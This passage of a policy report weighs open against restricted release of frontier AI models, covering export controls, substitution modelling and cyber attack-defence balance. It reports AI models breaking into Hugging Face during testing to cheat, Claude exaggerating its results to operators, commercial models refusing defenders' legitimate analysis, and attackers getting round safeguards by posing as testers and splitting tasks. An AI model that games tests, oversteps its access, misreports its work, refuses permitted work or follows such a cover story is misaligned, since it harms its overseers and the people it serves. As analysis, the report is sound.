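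No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it, according to ChinaTalk (2026). Four recent models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold, which a developer could avoid by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The third condition is the broadest and vaguest, because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't name one to follow. A fairly modest model might qualify by leading in a narrow area. Separate items would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and require licences for many of those trained on "important data".

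The draft exempts apps, websites and direct connections to the developer's computers, so foreigners could still use these models in those ways. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would also be exempt. Putting a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that owned the servers might get a licence automatically. The ministry has promised similarly easy treatment for open-source exports. If officials approve almost every application, the rules will barely affect China's open-weight developers. Otherwise, the largest new models may stay in China. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish their biggest models before the rules take effect.

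China's commerce ministry says it wants to stop non-state groups from using AI against critical infrastructure and to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Some of the proposed controls fit that explanation. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, says that China would ban exports of AI that generates malicious software able to evade detection and attack critical systems, and would require a licence to export some AI that finds software flaws.

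Other items look more like protection for Chinese industry. They include designs for advanced AI chips. In the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say the list should prevent core technologies from flowing abroad. The biomedical items include ownership of some new cell and gene therapies, and of treatments that use short strands of RNA to switch off chosen genes. These are valuable products and unlikely weapons. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a Chinese company might get automatic approval to license one abroad if it kept ownership.

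Exporters have had to register transfers of all 40 technologies since 16 October, including deals already under way. The bans and licences were still proposals when the comment period closed on 15 November. The Korean law firm Yulchon wrote on 1 December, in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), that the final scope was still to come. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also described the list as a proposal two days later.

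If Beijing does restrict new weights, the health ministry that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers could keep K3, but it might have to use K3's successor over the internet, where Moonshot or the Chinese government could cut off the ministry's access. An extortion gang could not download the successor and strip out its safeguards. Controlled access would therefore leave the ministry safer from the gang but more exposed to Beijing than it was with open weights.

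### Leaks, favourites and the people left out

Critics of controlled access doubt that secrets can be kept long enough to be useful. Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview without having a copy of its weights, but a thief could still take over a partner's account, or a partner could accidentally reveal an unfixed flaw. Other people may also find the same flaws independently. By September, the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, and a criminal could have found those too. Anthropic's 2 June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months.

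Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Anthropic was withholding very little. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. This is some evidence against Schneier, but the simulations tested carrying out an attack, which takes more than finding flaws. Anthropic says that models on general sale can already find large numbers of flaws, but are worse at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting what they find.

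Supporters of restriction reply that a short head start can be enough. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for well-staffed companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks. This argument is persuasive for companies that can repair their own products quickly, but much less so for the volunteers with a backlog of reports, and it is weaker still in biology, where preparation takes far longer. If a government starts preparing only once a dangerous biological model exists, it will probably have to restrict that model for years.

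Controlled access also requires someone to choose who gets it. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule is sensible but tends to favour large companies. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete with smaller security firms that had no access.

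Officials may not choose any better than companies. The White House stalled a wider release of Mythos, partly because computing power was scarce, and then briefly blocked access worldwide in June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that approval could come to depend as much on a company's relations with the government as on safety. They also worry that a developer that finds a biological risk in its next model will not report it if doing so might bring an arbitrary ban. Published rules and a civilian testing body would reduce both problems. Having no gatekeeper is also arbitrary, because one company can publish a model as capable as one that another company judged too dangerous to release, and everyone else bears the consequences.

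Few of the first Glasswing partners worked in power, water, health care or communications. In June, Anthropic added about 150 partners from more than 15 countries, many of them working in those fields. But it also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, the programme reached well under 1 per cent of them.

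Anthropic answers that people benefit from repairs to shared software without having access themselves. A clinic whose equipment uses wolfSSL is safer once the maintainers fix the flaw and someone installs the update. Many products share the same components, so these repairs protect many users. But they don't help a water company whose obscure control system no partner will examine. That company could use a public model now to look for simpler flaws, if it can afford someone to run the search and fix them.

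## Whom restriction delays

A small water company and a foreign intelligence service may both lack access to a withheld AI model, but the intelligence service has more ways to get something comparable. It might steal a model, copy one through distillation, or build its own. If it usually succeeds before the water company finds an alternative, withholding the model delays the defender longer than the attacker. Commey (2026) works out when this happens, and whether it is a good enough reason to publish, in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

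### Three groups looking for substitutes

Commey divides the people who might use a dangerous model into three groups. Capable adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, meaning another way to get a comparable capability. Defenders are the many separate organisations and software maintainers that protect systems. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get, but have almost no chance of finding a substitute.

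Commey assumes that if the developer keeps its model restricted, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, so the chance of finding one next month is the same however long the search has lasted. At a rate of λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives every group the capability immediately, so the average gain over restriction at year *t* is e^(−λt) of the capability per group.

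With Commey's starting rates, the position after one year is as follows:

| Group | Rate a year | Average wait | Chance of having a substitute | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 0.95 | 12.6 months | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17.1 months | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | No substitute expected | About 0 | Nearly 1.0 |

Restriction gives capable adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes at a higher rate. Commey discounts that time by 35 per cent a year, so earlier access counts for more. On that measure, defenders lose the equivalent of about 11 months of access on average, and capable adversaries lose about nine. Defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time.

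The comparison can easily reverse. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add 0.82 to the adversaries after a year and 0.22 to the defenders. A well-funded security industry facing a poorly funded terrorist group might be in roughly that position. The result also assumes both sides get equal use from the model. At the starting rates, if adversaries got about 1.3 times as much use from it as defenders, both sides would gain equally from release.

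### Release also helps people who had nothing

Release helps opportunists most, so the possibility that capable adversaries are faster than defenders does not justify it. Anyone comparing the gains from release has to decide how much harm a given amount of capability does in an attacker's hands and how much it prevents in a defender's.

Suppose both kinds of attacker do equal harm per unit. Over a year, release adds 0.39 units to capable adversaries and about 1.0 to opportunists, or 1.39 in total, and it adds 0.50 to defenders. Each unit of defence must then offset about 2.8 units of harm for release to do more good than harm. If opportunists do only a tenth as much harm per unit, the attackers' total counts as 0.49, and the required offset falls to about 1.0. Neither figure includes irreversible loss, and a permanent loss equal to 0.2 on the same scale would raise the lower figure to about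 1.4.

The case for release therefore depends heavily on how dangerous opportunists are. Commey lists their number and the harm they would do among six quantities that nobody has measured. In biology, a lack of practical skill may stop many of them from using what they download. In software, they may need less skill, but many will choose small targets.

Opportunists may also have better alternatives than Commey assumes. If another company publishes a comparable model after a year on average, opportunists can download it, and the figure of 2.8 falls to about 1.5. Without such a release, the figure rises to about 4.7 after two years, because many defenders would have found a substitute by then but opportunists would not have.

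Safeguards on open weights can help even though users can remove them, because a casual adversary may not bother or know how. A capable one will remove them. Commey initially assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of defensive work by 13 per cent. Both numbers are guesses, but separating the two effects is useful because a developer can test each one.

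If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one does not take that capability away and may only deprive defenders. The remaining reasons to withhold it, keeping it from opportunists and avoiding permanent losses, could still be strong enough.

### Can defenders use a head start?

A defender-first window succeeds, in Commey's calculation, if the chosen defenders finish installing their protection before capable adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders finish at a rate of *m* a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of *a*, and the window lasts *t* years, the chance of success is:

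*m*/(*m* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *a*)*t*))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

If defenders take six months on average (*m* = 2) and adversaries find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95, a half-year window has about a 52 per cent chance of working. Extending it to a full year raises the chance only to 64 per cent, and no window can raise it above 68 per cent. Commey assumes slightly faster defenders, with a rate of 2.5, which gives the half-year window a 60 per cent chance.

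Volunteers with a backlog like the one Project Glasswing created might take much longer. If they took two years on average, a half-year window would have an 18 per cent chance of working, and a one-year window would have a 26 per cent chance. Helping them finish in six months would raise the half-year window's chance to 52 per cent. A developer that restricts a model to protect such people should therefore probably fund repairs before it considers a longer restriction.

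Commey also ranks four policies: permanent restriction, a defender-first window followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with few safeguards. On the starting assumptions, a defender-first window of 1.72 years comes first, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards, and permanent restriction comes third.

That order deserves little weight, because Commey chose the numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. Commey tested how much the numbers matter by running 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, then repeating this with narrower and wider ranges for each input. Permanent restriction was best in 7.7 per cent of the combinations with the narrow ranges, 18.3 per cent with the middle ones and 32.3 per cent with the wide ones, where safeguarded release was best in 33.4 per cent. These percentages count combinations of assumptions,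 so they are not the probability that a policy is right.

In the middle ranges, the amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more than how quickly adversaries found substitutes. Permanent restriction was best in 25.3 per cent of cases where adversaries found substitutes slowly and 12.9 per cent where they found them quickly. It was best in 2.5 per cent of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. The size of the benefits from wider access had a similarly large effect. A government that knew exactly how fast foreign spies could copy a model would therefore still lack much of the information it needed to choose a policy.

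### How far behind are open models?

The closest measurements available show how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on hacking tasks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later figure from Epoch AI. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports a result from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open models took to reach scores the best closed models had already achieved.

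| Measurement | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
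| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

Open models lag closed ones by months, but how many months depends on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one that was nearly seven months old. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, so the shorter figures may be too low.

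It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap on hacking tasks had narrowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because their developers now find it harder to rent chips abroad and to distil American models.

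None of these lags is a substitution rate like those Commey uses. A criminal gang may take months to put a new open model to use, while an intelligence service may have stolen something better before the model came out. An open release also reaches the intelligence service, the water company and the gang on the same day. Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which leaves out such shared events. If foreign open releases are the main source of substitutes, restriction delays everyone by a similar amount, and its main security benefit is the head start it gives the chosen defenders.

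Suppose a comparable open model appears after exactly four months, and adversaries have no quicker route. Defenders who take six months on average have a 49 per cent chance of finishing before it appears. If the model takes nine months to appear, their chance rises to 78 per cent. A few extra months therefore matter a good deal to defenders who can work at that speed.

### What Kimi K3 can replace

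A substitute may be good enough for one task and useless for another. AISI and CAISI showed this when they tested Kimi K3 together in July, a few days before Moonshot published its weights.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which K3 tried to write exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack) for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But K3 never wrote an exploit that would let an attacker run any code on the target, the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

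In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

So for someone who wants to break into an up-to-date browser, K3 is a poor substitute, but it may already be adequate for attacking a small, badly protected organisation. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. However, the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways, because it had no defenders and the evaluators gave the models their initial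 access.

The practical gap may also be smaller than the gap in scores. The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers use the models with those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal without special access may therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses.

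We can also infer little from these results about the next generation of models. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The institute warned that the lag it had measured did not predict how soon open models would match them.

### Routes round a restriction

Attackers can sometimes use the restricted model itself. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations by claiming to be testing their defences. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Keeping the weights private let Anthropic catch the group but did not delay it.

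Distillation is harder to prove, and much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute. The White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation within a week of K3's announcement, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The companies that signed July's open letter rejected the charge that Kimi used stolen material. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* explains that they also want the law to treat distillation separately from theft, because every major developer trains on model outputs in some form.

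Blocking users by country does not work well against distillation. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic has acted against distillation carried out through subsidiaries in Singapore, and compares the problem with spyware, whose sellers move when one country tightens its rules. Developers can also hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which leaves a copier less to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in hacking. That is plausible, because a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier no examples of them to train on.

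Governments and companies that can train their own models can get the chips to do so in several ways, and smuggling is only one of them. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies American competition with China, found that Chinese buyers use both legal and illegal channels, but most of its main findings concern gaps in the rules. China uses loopholes in the rules on remote access and servicing, and it also lawfully buys large volumes of advanced chips. In January 2026, the United States began reviewing sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of applying a presumption against them.

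Closing the gaps seems to have some effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls reduce Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that developers are adapting with more efficient methods. Both can be true if the controls slow developers without stopping them.

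Theft would avoid the lag altogether. The *International AI Safety Report* lists no confirmed public cases, but this is only weak reassurance, since a thief would try to hide the theft and the victim might never notice it.

Defenders can use few of these routes. A hospital can't steal a model or open thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it probably can't train its own. Even a legitimate account may not be enough. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, its staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The safeguards clearly hindered the victim here, but this is a single case, and Commey notes that nobody has counted how often such refusals happen or how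 long they delay a defender.

### What governments can still control after publication

Anyone can download K3, but few can run it themselves. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion weights alone would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. OpenAI designed the larger version of gpt-oss to run on one 80-gigabyte chip. The health ministry that wants K3 on its own servers would need a large computing cluster, and the extortion gang is even less likely to have one.

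Both could rent access from a company that hosts the model, and this need not cost much. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A host can monitor its customers and close their accounts, so a very large open model remains partly controllable while most people have to rent it. But a customer whom one host rejects can try another, perhaps in a different country, and control will weaken as smaller models reach the same ability.

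Export law does little to restrict the published files themselves. An earlier American rule would have required licences to export the weights of some very large models, but it exempted published weights, as *The open weight paradox* points out. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the government announced that it would rescind the wider set of AI export rules. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

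The most obvious restrictions are physical. Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips and the rental of computing power, which limits how many copies of a model an adversary can run at once. This would hamper a state that wanted to run thousands of AI agents much more than a gang that needed only one. The United States already requires a licence to export advanced chips when a company based in China is involved, wherever the chips are going.

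Controls on chipmaking equipment affect future models. According to Just Security, export controls can still gain time and keep leverage over such equipment, but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. These controls can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model it has already trained, though Beijing could if its draft export list becomes law and officials refuse licences.

Slowing the next open model would hold back a hostile government, but also the organisations that rely on open models for defence. If a chip shortage delayed the successor to GLM-5.2 by six months, Hugging Face's staff would wait six months longer for a better model to use when a commercial one refused their requests.

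## Attack and defence in software when both sides have the same models

Suppose an extortion gang and the firm that wrote a hospital's booking system download the same open model on the same day. If both use it to search the booking system, they may well find the same flaw, which the gang can exploit and the firm can remove. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that AI that finds flaws is even more valuable for defence than for attack, because a patch permanently stops attackers from using the flaw.

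That is true only of computers with the patch installed. The firm has to confirm the flaw, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and send it to customers, and then the hospital has to install it. Until then, the gang can get in through this flaw or another one. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, lists among the attacker's traditional advantages that defenders have a vast number of entry points to secure, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

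### Why more searching can help either side

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder. They imagine a system with *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, with neither side's finds depending on the other's. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. On average, the number of useful flaws is:

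*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If the system has ten flaws and both sides make the same effort, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and then helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern for armies. A thin defensive line leaves gaps that a larger invading force can exploit, but a defender with enough troops can cover the whole front. They expect missiles to be an exception, where increases on both sides would keep favouring the attacker, because some interceptors always miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them.

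When an attacker needs only one flaw, the averages in the table make the defender's position look better than it is, because the defender gains little until it has found nearly all the flaws. If each side finds nine of the ten flaws, there is only a one in ten chance that both miss the same one, so the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of knowing a flaw that the defender doesn't.

Defenders should benefit when both sides use the same AI model. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the flaws each side finds are unrelated, but noted that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. In an early sign of this overlap, VulnCheck has seen several researchers report the same AI-discovered flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because greater effort may help attackers at first while greater overlap helps defenders.

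They also assumed that nobody adds new flaws during the search. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined how quickly testers run out of flaws to find. If discoveries fall off sharply, fast testing can uncover most of the flaws, perhaps before the software goes on sale. If they fall off slowly, faster testing may just give attackers more flaws to use and defenders more to repair. AI is also writing a lot of new software. Schneier expects much of it to be custom-made, so outsiders can't easily study the code, and some of it to exist only briefly. But he also expects many of these programs to stay on networks for a long time, and some to end up in shared libraries where attackers can examine them.

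The most doubtful assumption is that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker once the defender has found it. If defenders repair in time only a fraction *f* of the flaws they find, the attacker has *A* × (*N* − *fD*)/*N* usable flaws. As both sides increase their effort equally, this number starts to fall before they have found every flaw only if *f* is more than a half. If both sides found all ten flaws, the attacker would have one left if the defenders repaired nine, and almost nine left if they repaired one in eight.

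### How quickly defenders make repairs

On 2 November 2026, the dashboard for Anthropic's search showed 5,087 flaws reported to open-source maintainers and 629 fixed, or about one in eight. On 22 May, it had shown 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects and 97 known patches, according to a message to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Between those dates, the share fixed doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still open tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

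Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. This probably overstates the problem, because some reports are mistaken, some fixes go unannounced, and maintainers seem to deal with the worst flaws first. Futurum's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* counts 75 of 530 flaws patched in the programme's early weeks, which is only 14 per cent even though the count apparently covers only the more serious reports. The two-week average for fixing a serious bug presumably excludes bugs that are still unfixed.

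Maintainers were already short of time. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes volunteers under more stress than ever, partly because they receive a growing number of security reports, many written by AI. Anthropic has committed $4 million to a project that helps maintainers, according to Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery*. That would be less than $800 for each flaw reported by November. Mozilla, by contrast, has paid staff. It patched 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped it find in Firefox, and most copies of a browser update automatically.

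A patch also has to reach users. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days after finding it or, if a patch appears sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic explains that this gives people time to update before attackers can exploit the flaw. The delay protects users less if attackers run the same model and can find the flaw themselves in the first week. So although the overlap favours defenders in theory, in practice it helps only those who act quickly. Firefox's developers may fix a flaw before the gang finds it, but a volunteer with a long backlog may not fix it in time.

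Many organisations also depend on software that no large company will repair for them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that lag behind in security, explains that customers get some of the benefit when Apple secures its devices or Google its data centres, but they often run home-made programs that need their own investment. *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*, from the British industry body ADS, reports a warning that AI will quickly expose organisations that patch slowly or put off replacing old systems. A hospital whose scanner no longer gets patches can only isolate the machine from the rest of its network or buy a new one.

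There may be no single answer to whether equal access favours attack or defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "balance" to mean different things, including cost, damage and difficulty, and argues that governments should try to shift the balance towards defence whichever side is ahead. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* recommends defences that protect many users at once, much as one attack can hit many victims. An automatic update to a widely used component is one example.

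Better software repairs would not stop every attack, either, because an employee could still sell a password. RUSI, a British defence research institute, published a commentary arguing that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will move to areas where people can still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the help of insiders.

### Publishing a flaw and publishing a model

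Supporters of open models often borrow their reasoning from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find once the maker has had time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that reasoning applies to AI. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers who published similar models replied that bad actors would build their own anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy was not real security.

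Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments for publishing often work for software flaws because attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, so publishing it helps them less. Programmers can also often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and can be distributed over the internet at almost no cost.

Physical locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country in the 1960s to build a bomb but wouldn't have helped anyone build a better bunker.

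Attacks that use AI often exploit human habits, which, like physical locks, are hard to replace. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it could involve monitoring ordinary calls and raising false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

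An open model that can hack falls between these cases. Programmers can patch the individual flaws it finds, so the precedent from computer security gives some support for releasing it. But a single patch can't deal with a published model as it can with a published flaw, because the model can keep finding new flaws. It can also write deceptive messages to a hospital's staff.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a developer releases. A paper mainly helps skilled engineers, while trained weights also help people who couldn't afford to train a model. For hacking, this suggests that organised criminals would gain more than a leading intelligence service or a complete beginner.

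Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers who are deciding whether to publish a model to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject, as a reason for an individual to publish, the argument developers often make that withholding a model is pointless because someone else will soon publish one like it. Their advice is sensible for people who can agree on a norm, but less useful to an American company that expects a Chinese competitor to publish regardless.

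### Attackers on a hosted model

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made similar predictions for the years up to 2027. It expected AI to make intrusions more frequent and more damaging, mostly by improving familiar techniques. It predicted that only very capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models, and the release of capable open models would probably make this easier.

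The Chinese espionage campaign that misused Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 partly fits this. Its targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group relied mostly on freely available security tools and wrote little new malicious software. But it also adapted a commercial model, even though it was a capable state group and the NCSC had expected mainly weaker groups to do so.

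Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that people chose the targets and approved the important steps but left most of the rest to the model. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the model's work. At its busiest, the campaign made several requests a second, far more than human hackers could have managed.

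A few intrusions succeeded, including some against high-value targets, but Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all its findings. Anthropic thinks that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale. That may be right, but the campaign is weak evidence for it, because this group was well funded and professionally organised.

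The operators posed as security testers and divided the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. Hosting the model did not prevent this, but it helped Anthropic stop the campaign. Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity, and over the next ten days it closed the group's accounts as it identified them, warned the organisations affected and contacted the authorities. If the group had been running an open model on its own machines, no provider could have done any of this. The group could still have moved to another model afterwards.

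AI has become better at hacking since then. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reported that by June 2026 the length of the operations that leading models could reliably complete alone was doubling roughly every five months, based on figures from the UK AI Security Institute. By then, Google had also disrupted the first known campaign in which attackers had used AI to help exploit a previously unknown flaw. The NCSC had warned in April that AI would increasingly find the flaws in poorly secured systems, whether defenders or attackers were using it.

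### Defenders on an open model

The UK Government has tried to find unknown flaws in its public code before attackers do, holding weekly sessions in which teams searched the code with leading AI models. It publishes most of its new code by default, so attackers can search it too. The NCSC's director of operations said in June that officials were finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find, but he gave no figure for how many they had fixed. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC on other uses for defenders, including detecting attackers who have already broken in.

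Hugging Face needed that kind of help during the break-in of July 2026. The intruder got into part of its systems through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. An AI-assisted alarm detected the break-in, but commercial models then refused to do much of the analysis. Fortune (2026) identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

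The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, so they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. Within hours, they had traced the intruder's movements and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this would usually take days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and using open models to reconstruct it when the two companies made contact.

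OpenAI was involved because the intruder was a group of its own AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. During testing by OpenAI, they broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on the test. So the defenders did useful work with a weaker model than the attackers had. Withholding the strongest model from the public also did not protect Hugging Face from it, because OpenAI was still running it in tests.

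The signatories of the industry letter on open weights could fairly cite this as a case in which a defender needed an open model. But GLM-5.2 mainly helped Hugging Face understand a break-in that had already happened. The company stopped the attack with ordinary security measures: it closed the original flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Hugging Face is also an AI company with its own computers and specialists, and a hospital without them might not have been able to run the model at all. One successful investigation can't be weighed against the attacks that open models have made easier, because the number of those attacks is unknown.

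Better access to closed models might have solved much of the same problem. Anthropic's staff had used Claude extensively to analyse the records of the 2025 espionage campaign, so a provider can evidently allow this work when it trusts the user. According to Futurum, a month after the Hugging Face intrusion OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers, one for defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches, the other for authorised research into flaws and how attackers could exploit them. Hugging Face told the providers about the refusals but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to test a capable model on their own machines before an emergency. That would still be useful to a company with vetted access, because it might not want to send stolen passwords to another firm during an attack.

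Closed models carried out both of these attacks, and the defenders used the open model. But attacks by hosted models are easier to trace, so these cases do not show that open models are safer. OpenAI could identify the models that attacked Hugging Face because it was running them, whereas if a gang uses an open model, its victims may never learn that the intruder was an AI.

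## Attack and defence in biology when tools spread

Even if equal access to AI eventually favours defenders in software, it may not do so in biology. If an intruder wrecks a hospital's computers, the staff can wipe the machines and restore them from a backup, but they can't restore patients that way. Computer worms copy themselves much as viruses do, but a software company can send a repair to a million machines overnight. Protecting a million people takes a vaccine that works, trials to show that it is safe, a factory, cold storage, and people to give the injections.

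### A pathogen needs no further help

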